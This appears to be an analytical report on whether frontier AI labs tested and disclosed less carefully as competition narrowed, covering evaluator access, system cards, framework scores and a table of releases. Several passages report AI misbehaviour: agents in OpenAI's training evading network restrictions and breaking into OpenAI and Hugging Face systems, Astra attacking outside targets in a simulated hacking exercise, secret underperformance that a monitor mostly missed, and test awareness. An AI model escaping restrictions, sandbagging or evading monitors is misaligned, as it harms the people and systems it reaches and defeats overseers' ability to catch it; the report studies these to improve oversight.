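Charnock and colleagues read the EU code as requiring at least level 1 access for 20 business days. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The researchers found no company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no case of outsiders doing white-box testing on a closed model. They relied on public information, so companies may have given more access than they reported.

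Advocates of longer tests mainly argue that a hurried test can make a dangerous model look safe. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try known attacks, which reveal obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs for long tasks, or repeat a run that broke down. If the model fails at a dangerous task, they may not know whether it lacks the ability or they tested it badly. More time also helps evaluators correct the opposite mistake of overstating a danger.

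Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a shorter testing period. Evaluators who can see the model's probabilities, for example, need far fewer samples to estimate how often it would give a harmful answer. Some faults, such as a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, are very hard to find from the model's answers alone. A count of testing days therefore means little unless the depth of access is also known, and it leaves out how many people did the testing.

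### Was the tested model the released one?

Longer tests must start earlier, and the developer may change the model before launch, so it is worth checking whether the version an evaluator tested is the one customers received.

OpenAI said it had fixed a flaw in GPT-5.5's defences against misuse for hacking, and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix in the launch version. But AISI, the British government's evaluator, couldn't properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's account of whether the fix worked.

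There can be good reasons to test a version of a model that differs from the released one. Evaluators want a model without safeguards when they measure its most dangerous abilities, and one with the final safeguards when they measure how well those safeguards work. A careful release needs both tests, and a yes or no in a table isn't enough to tell whether both were done.

### System cards and staged access

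It is easy to check whether a lab published a system card and how many days after the release it did so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although xAI promised in its safety framework to share test results.

A card shows that a developer disclosed information about a model, but not that it tested the model well. A developer that tests harder will usually find more faults, so a thorough card can make its model look worse than a rival's model with a thin card. Cards also change after launch. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three dates in September 2026. One revision added that a lack of failures in its alignment tests didn't establish that the model was reliable elsewhere, and another corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. The launch-day versions are therefore the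 right ones to compare.

Staged access means giving some people a model before others, or giving certain abilities only to vetted users. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to explain why this can help defend against hacking. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write code to exploit it, while a defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it, distribute it and wait for users to install it. If both get a new AI model on the same day, both work faster, but the attacker still has less to do. If defenders get it first, the head start can make up for their extra work. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

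The result depends on a panel of language models' rough estimates of how quickly each side would work. It also assumes that attackers stay a generation behind, so the protection would shrink as soon as a rival sold an equally capable model. Landolt and colleagues note that safety frameworks cover whether to deploy a model but don't specify when each group should get it.

Staged access is easy to overrate as an indicator of care. A company may stage a launch because it is short of chips or wants publicity from well-known early customers. A head start of a few days is also too short for most defenders to finish repairs.

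### Safeguards at each capability threshold

A developer's care can be measured by which thresholds in its safety framework it thinks a model has reached, and which safeguards it then applied. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

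The developer both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. Even a developer acting in good faith can find this difficult. OpenAI set provisional Critical thresholds for three new biology tests with the help of internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. A developer can also remove a threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific limits that Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests, but that the final version left them out.

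Counting safeguards doesn't show how well they work. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. When the company told Astra to underperform secretly on a coding benchmark, the first layer of this monitoring caught about 2% of cases. In another test, a specialised monitor that could see the model's reasoning and actions always detected when Astra was secretly working on a hard mathematics problem.

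### Scoring the safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its own decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well, and 100% on one where its commitment is exemplary. At least two other researchers reviewed each initial score.

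| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

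Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest score, 8%. Scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and older industries took decades to reach it. But the last row shows that a company could score 54% just by adopting the best commitments its competitors had already made.

Two of the weaknesses are directly relevant to competition. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, so a company under pressure could continue without violating its framework. Several also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs too, and all of them will still be following their frameworks.

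The scores measure written promises, so a company with good private practices will still score badly if its document is vague, and one with detailed promises will score well even if it breaks them. The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. Meta is a point ahead of Google DeepMind in this ranking, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

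Framework scores are of limited use for comparing releases, because all of a company's models share one framework until the company revises it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version in the table. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese followers, had published no framework to score.

### Time to build and time to check

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that developers publish two numbers for every new generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it decided in advance. The review should establish what the model can now do, where people can no longer trust it, and what remains unexplained.

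Neither number has a correct value, and a review need not take as long as training. The proposal is meant to reveal what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt", which builds up when a developer moves to the next stage before anyone has properly assessed the problems from the last one. Each developer would also publish in advance what a review must complete before the next stage can begin.

The researchers draw on an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. If people with full access needed two months to recognise a problem, a one-week outside test could easily miss a similar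 one.

A developer could manipulate both numbers by starting to time the building late or by defining the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hard questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to do the timing eventually, though a developer could start publishing its own figures immediately. They also warn that a review can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent".

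### Speed and care

The interval between releases measures speed and is a poor substitute for any of these indicators. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 19 days after Astra. The short interval is weak evidence of haste, because both are cheaper models that OpenAI placed at the High level in cybersecurity, below Astra's Critical, and it gave them safeguards it had already built for GPT-5.6.

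Testing time can mislead in the same way, because computers can run many tests at once. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. With 1,000 of these chips running at once, that work would take just over eight days. Human evaluators can't speed up their work this way when they have to think of a new test, read the results and decide what to try next.

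### A scorecard for GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a useful example because OpenAI published a long system card on the day of release. The table shows each indicator for Astra, based on that card, OpenAI's launch announcement and the framework scores.

| Indicator | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| End of training to release | **Not public.** Release began on September 3, 2026 |
| Days of outside access | Apollo Research: 3. AISI: "limited", with no figure. **Not public** for the other evaluators |
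| Depth of outside access | Apollo: black-box, with written reasoning for two days. Four private firms: some grey-box access. **Partly not public** for others |
| Tested version and released version | Apollo had a "near-final" version. **Not public:** what changed afterwards |
| System card | Yes, on the day of release |
| Staged or restricted access | Selected organisations first, paying users within days. Less restricted hacking tools for defenders planned for later weeks |
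| Thresholds reached | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, below High in AI self-improvement |
| Main added safeguards | Stronger refusals, monitoring of reasoning and actions, tighter controls on internal use |
| Framework score | 33% in December 2025, second of 12 |
| Time to build | **Not public** |
| Time to check | **Not public** |

The card omits the training date but contains two clues to it. OpenAI built two of its alignment tests after training had finished, so at least some time passed between training and release. It also tested Astra on software flaws that became public from June to August, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Neither clue shows how many days passed between training and release, partly because reinforcement learning can continue long after a developer stops collecting text.

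Astra does well on disclosure and on the safeguards OpenAI described. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that a new model of this class must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Most of these indicators would not capture that precaution because it comes before release. OpenAI also blocked the public version from writing working exploits, even for defenders.

Outside testing of Astra is the weak point. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the short time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. AISI ran out of time for some of its planned tests of whether people could monitor Astra during long tasks.

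AISI's other results show that a second evaluator can find behavior that the developer's own test missed. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked a system outside its assigned task. AISI built a different simulation, in which a hacking exercise seemed to have internet access by accident, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, so it might attack less often in a real one. AISI was still testing this when OpenAI released the model, a small example of the review debt that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe.

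## Have testing and disclosure weakened as leads have narrowed?

Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. By April 2025 they had only days with the company's newest models, and some outside testers described equally short periods in 2026. Testing time therefore fell over the same years that the leading labs drew level. Several developers have also added provisions about competitors to their safety rules. Disclosure, however, has decreased in some ways and increased in others. In the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level, both began giving outside evaluators much deeper access.

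### From months to days

The claim about OpenAI comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which had eight sources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that they were OpenAI staff or outside testers, and that they had "just days" for work that would normally take several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week, and quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

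The sources also told the newspaper that OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This is unusually direct evidence for the link that race models predict between competition and less careful releases, because people close to the work gave competition as the reason. But they were anonymous, people unhappy with their employer are more likely to talk to a reporter, and staff can be wrong about why executives chose a release date.

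Outsiders can partly check one of the complaints. OpenAI had promised to test what a determined criminal could get from its models by training them further on specialist material, such as biology data, and measuring how much more dangerous they became. The sources said it had run these tests only on older, weaker models. The company's safety report for o3-mini fits that account. The Decoder notes that the report includes such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

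The sources also objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models. OpenAI answered that these versions were nearly identical to the final ones, and that automated tests had sped up the process. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

A few days later OpenAI put the same reasoning into its safety framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests that can "keep up with this faster cadence". The *Preparedness Framework* itself requires these tests for every covered model. OpenAI does slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, when its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, wants more evidence. It will bring in outside evaluators if it judges that a release needs deeper testing and they are "available and feasible".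 So OpenAI can follow its written rules and still release a model after mostly automated tests.

The fall from six months to a few days probably overstates the change. OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, so the company had some version of the model for far longer than testers had the late version. GPT-4's six months may cover work on many successive versions. The table lists these two figures with the other public ones, including Charnock and colleagues' figures for Anthropic's Sonnet models.

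| Model | Release | Who tested it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | 6 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Staff and outside testers | Days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | About a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Outside evaluators | About a week |
| Unnamed models | Around July 2026 | Some outside testers | Days, where they once had weeks |
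| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The entry for July 2026 comes from Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, whose sources described other problems besides a lack of time. Testers often share one connection to the model, and the developer caps the number of requests, so they reach the cap before they can run a large test. Tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder hacking test built on unpublished software flaws, and a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A week of testing therefore provides less human scrutiny than it did in 2023, when models were easier to challenge.

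Almost all of the drop in testing time in the table came between GPT-4 and o3. OpenAI first lost its lead in the middle of that period, in February 2024, so the timing is consistent with an effect of competition. But the table has no figures for 2024, so we can't tell whether testing got shorter before or after rivals caught up. Since the spring of 2025, the margin between the top two labs has varied from zero to five ECI points, while the known test periods have stayed at about a week or less. This suggests that test length doesn't closely follow the margin, but the evidence is weak because the figures come from different companies and different kinds of tester.

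A longer interval between assessments can also mean better testing. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring comprehensive assessments of its models every six months instead of every three. It explained that its latest round had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It said the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

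### Late cards and longer reports

The best-known lapses in disclosure happened in the spring and summer of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a card on August 20, six weeks later.

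The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". The company decides which models count as frontier models, so it could release a model without a system card and not break the promise. It has more reliably published cards for its flagship models, and it released GPT-6 Astra's long card on the same day as the model.

Competition could explain these three cases. Google had just taken first place when it left out the card, and xAI was one to three months behind the leaders. But GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model for software developers, well below OpenAI's best, so OpenAI had little reason to rush it through safety review to win first place. It is just as plausible that OpenAI thought the card wasn't worth the effort.

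Scores for whole companies show no consistent trend. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. In 2025 the researchers changed some of the questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so part of the fall probably reflects a stricter test and a different group of companies. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index found that nearly all leading developers report capability scores, but their reporting on safety and fairness benchmarks is patchy.

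Safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, have improved. From December 2024 to December 2025, Anthropic went from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. A panel of independent experts judges each company's safety practices as a whole, and companies can describe their practices to the panel through the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025).

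The two results are compatible because a developer can improve its safety work while publishing less about its data and computing power, the facts a close rival would most want. Anthropic gave rivals' interest in such facts as its reason for redacting METR's assessment of its research speed. If competition does reduce disclosure, labs will probably withhold details of how they build their models before they withhold safety test results. OpenAI and Anthropic were exceptions in late 2026, when both published their pre-training losses despite being nearly level.

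Some safety documents have become much longer. Anthropic now publishes periodic Risk Reports, which set out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of these reports at first, but found that the company had disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself.

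Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also sets rules for outside review. Within a week of sending the report to its board, the company sends it to at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers see nearly everything and may publish criticism that omits confidential details. METR (2026), for example, released separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, one from February 11 and one from March 3. No comparable rules for outside review existed when OpenAI released GPT-4.

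METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's February risk report poorly argued despite its length. The schedule of these reports is a bigger limitation. Anthropic intends them to be more thorough than its system cards but less frequent, and each covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 only ten weeks apart, so a model may already be in use or out of date by the time the most careful public account of its dangers, and outside criticism of that account, are published.

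### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones ("we may adjust our requirements"). OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can help. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this provision.

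OpenAI's framework sets conditions for changing its safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

If two companies both followed this last condition, neither could cut its safeguards below the other's, so they could not weaken them step by step in response to each other. The condition offers no protection against a third company that follows no such rule, because both could then lower their safeguards almost to that company's level. As more developers approach the frontier, it becomes more likely that one of them will be careless, which would allow the others to lower their safeguards too.

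OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create and the public evidence about those companies' safeguards. Because this is part of the ordinary review, the group can factor in a careless competitor without OpenAI announcing any change in its requirements. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might include this comparison.

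OpenAI is not unusual in this respect. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. According to the analysis, this is often the right question to ask. A company that withholds a dangerous ability protects nobody if anyone can get it elsewhere. But to use the argument honestly, a company has to know what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and it may not have that information.

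Anthropic's rules changed more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original version required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

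Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen". The policy now separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic won't promise to follow those recommendations alone. An appendix lists what it will do in three situations.

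| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures overall, and delay if necessary |
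| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Under the written policy in the first row, Anthropic's duty to delay now depends on the size of its lead, which is very close to the leader's strategy in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

"Highly capable" means models that can replace Anthropic's researchers or that reach the speed-up threshold, which the company said in early November it might be about to meet. Even with the five-point lead it took that month, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close, so the commitment in the first row probably would not have applied.

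None of the rows covers a rival that is both close and careless, the situation that most worries race theorists. In that case Anthropic still has its baseline plans, but no specific duty to delay. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so even where the appendix doesn't require it. It took a step of this kind in November, when it postponed pre-training even though OpenAI was level with it. The weaker written commitments therefore haven't stopped Anthropic from being cautious, but they have made caution optional, which matters most when the company has a lot to lose from a delay.

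The dates of these changes fit the narrowing of leads only loosely. OpenAI added its clause in the same spring that Google took first place for the first time. But when Anthropic gave up its pledge, OpenAI had been ahead on the ECI for more than two months, and Anthropic had been competing with close rivals for two years. Both companies named competition as the reason, which is better evidence of a link than the dates.

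OpenAI's framework has also had a problem that has more to do with speed than with rivals. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had preliminary evidence by August 18, 2026, that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The company was still rewriting the framework at that point, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and it released Astra about two weeks later. However, it had accepted new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, a real burden for a lab in a close race.

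It is disputed whether OpenAI also cut its safety staff. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Evaluators inside the labs

Even a long test period just before release would miss some dangers that now worry evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal uses of a model, or how staff respond when something looks wrong. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees.

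Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, 2026, that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI checking how well the company's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's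 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Four months is far longer than the three days Apollo had with Astra in September. But Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but considers Altman's pledge unmet, because each group can see only what its agreed topic requires. Anthropic's arrangement also has limits, since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report.

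Outside access grew most in the autumn of 2026, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were trading first place and then tied. This timing fits poorly with the idea that a small gap makes both labs less careful. It fits better with labs copying one another, since Mowshowitz describes Altman's September pledge as a response to a similar one from Anthropic. Copying may not be the whole explanation, because both companies had also made commitments on independent evaluation under that month's White House accord.

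It will take a few months to learn how much the evaluators were able to examine. Apollo's four months run until about mid-March 2027, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

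## Were releases less careful when rivals were close?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and no rival came within five points of it on the ECI that year. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level. These two releases fit the idea that close competition makes developers less careful, but several releases between them don't. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, even though its public models trailed OpenAI's. That summer OpenAI paused some of its training while the two companies were about a point apart.

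### Ten releases and a pause

The table lists ten releases, plus the weeks in August 2026 when OpenAI held Astra back. The second column shows how many ECI points the developer was ahead of or behind its best rival, first on the day before the release and then with the new model counted. Google, for example, was 4.5 points behind OpenAI before it released Gemini 3 Pro and 2.8 points ahead afterwards. Both numbers matter because a developer plans its testing while still in the old position, but already knows roughly how good the new model is. The third column counts the days since that rival's last flagship release.

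Most of the scores come from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026. The table uses scaling01's estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview, and launch scores of 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra. A dash means that the item was outside the comparison, not that the developer kept the information secret.

| Release | ECI gap, before → after | Days since rival's flagship | Testing | Disclosure | Access |
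|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | – → +16.5 | 18 (Meta) | Six months | System card | Public |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | −4.5 → +2.8 | 5 (OpenAI) | – | – | Public |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | −2.8 → +2.0 | 23 (Google) | – | – | Public |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | −5.1 → −1.2 | 0 (OpenAI) | METR reviewed the risk reports | Sabotage risk report dated six days later | Public |
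| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 5, 2026 | +2.0 → +1.2 | 0 (Anthropic) | – | – | Public, probably with new hacking safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | −3.6 → about +2.5 | 4 to 7 weeks (OpenAI) | Epoch AI and METR had early access | – | Selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23, 2026 | +2.6 → +5.8 | 7 (Anthropic) | AISI tested GPT-5.5 but couldn't check its final safeguards | System card | Public |
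| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | −4.0 → +0.8 | 47 (OpenAI) | Some customers had early access | Long system card | Public with extra safeguards; Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| Astra held back, August 7, 2026 | −0.8 | 14 (Anthropic) | OpenAI expanded its safeguard tests | Notices on August 7 and 18 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 1, 2026 | +0.8 → about +2 | 54 (OpenAI) | METR and others, length – | System card on the day | Public with extra safeguards; Mythos 5.1 for vetted users |
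| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | about −2 → +2 | 2 (Anthropic) | Apollo had three days; AISI didn't finish | System card on the day | Selected organisations first; advanced hacking tools restricted |

GPT-5.5 Pro has the widest lead in the table after GPT-4, at 5.8 points over the best public rival. Mythos Preview's lead of about 2.5 points was slightly smaller than Gemini 3 Pro's. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead only in hacking, so whether its lead counts as wide depends on which ability a developer cares about.

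### GPT-4

GPT-4 is the only model in the table with a wide lead by any measure. On release day, its closest rival in Epoch AI's data was Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scored 16.5 points lower. This gap may exaggerate the lead, because the data contain no models from before 2023, but later releases confirm that the lead was large. Google's PaLM 2 was 11.5 points below GPT-4 in May, and Anthropic's Claude Instant was still 5.1 points below it in August.

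In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader far enough ahead can take every precaution it wants. OpenAI's six months of testing for GPT-4, which The Decoder contrasts with the few days for o3, seem to fit that model. But OpenAI had other reasons to go slowly. GPT-4 was much more capable than earlier models, and evaluators probably had few ready-made tests for its most dangerous abilities.

OpenAI also couldn't know how close Google or Anthropic was. If its executives feared that a rival was about to release a similar model, they tested GPT-4 for six months despite the pressure, and its release would count against the prediction instead of for it.

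### Why did Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's stated reason was the model's hacking ability, and outside evidence supports it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can write working exploits, into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Landolt and colleagues note that AISI found it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in from start to finish. Epoch AI and METR tested the model before its release.

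In Landolt and colleagues' model, giving defenders a head start also works better than keeping the AI model from everyone, which would leave the attackers' advantage unchanged. The developer weighs the benefit of the head start against what it loses by delaying public release.

In theory, a lead lowers the commercial cost of restricting a dangerous model and makes the restriction more useful. While no rival sells an equally capable model, the developer loses fewer customers by waiting, and attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere.

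Anthropic's behavior after its lead shrank helps to separate the two explanations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. On the hacking benchmarks, GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview still had an advantage. But Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* calls the two models "clearly tied" on AISI's tests, where the largest difference it describes is a score of 3 against 2. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview mainly because its lead meant it would lose little by waiting, it should have opened the model soon after GPT-5.5's release. Instead, it waited another 47 days, then released Fable 5 with extra safeguards and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners.

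Anthropic also gave up its chance of a higher public ranking. On the ECI, its best public model was 3.6 points behind OpenAI's before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 5.8 points behind after GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have made the two companies about level, which would have been a strong reason to release it if Anthropic had cared mostly about first place.

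The model's danger explains Anthropic's decision to restrict it better than Anthropic's lead does, because the restriction outlasted much of the lead. Danger can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, and AISI's tests found that it had a similar level of hacking ability. The two companies may have had different safeguards ready, or different views of the risk.

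### Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro five days after OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and took first place by 2.8 points. OpenAI responded 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Reports of an internal alarm at OpenAI in those weeks, if accurate, would show that its executives felt pressure from Google, but not whether anyone shortened a safety test.

The scores suggest that OpenAI had done most of the work on GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 Pro appeared. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1, which had come out 28 days earlier. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 3.7 points is about three months of progress. The launch date was the easiest thing for OpenAI to change in the 23 days between Gemini 3 Pro's release and GPT-5.2's. Launching earlier could have cut into safety testing, product improvements, or neither.

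GPT-5.1 would be a good comparison for GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a lead of 3.4 points over the best rival and GPT-5.2 four weeks later, when it was 2.8 points behind. The safety framework was the same, and most other things that could affect care had little time to change. If outside evaluators had much less time with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1, that would be stronger evidence that competition affects care than the contrast between GPT-4 and Astra, which are three and a half years apart. The comparison in the table lacks those test periods, so neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3 Pro can support a conclusion.

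### Two launches on February 5

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, and the two models scored 1.2 points apart. The competition was very close, but the companies started from different positions. The day before, Anthropic had been 5.1 points behind OpenAI, and OpenAI had been two points ahead of Google.

OpenAI seems to have added protections when it launched GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the company's first deployment of a model with High hacking ability to February, and GPT-5.3 Codex is the only OpenAI model from that month in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since.

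The record for Opus 4.6 is mixed. Anthropic wrote a separate report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work and let METR review it, which is more scrutiny than most models get. But the first version METR reviewed is dated February 11, six days after the model's release to customers. METR also criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report on automated research.

A company rushing to catch up might produce thin evidence, but so might a company writing a new kind of report, and METR agreed with the main conclusion. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how many days evaluators had with each model before launch.

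### GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a release that didn't wait for an outside check, since AISI hadn't been able to verify the model's final defences against misuse for hacking. Transformer argues that this might have been acceptable in 2023 but isn't now that models pose risks to national security.

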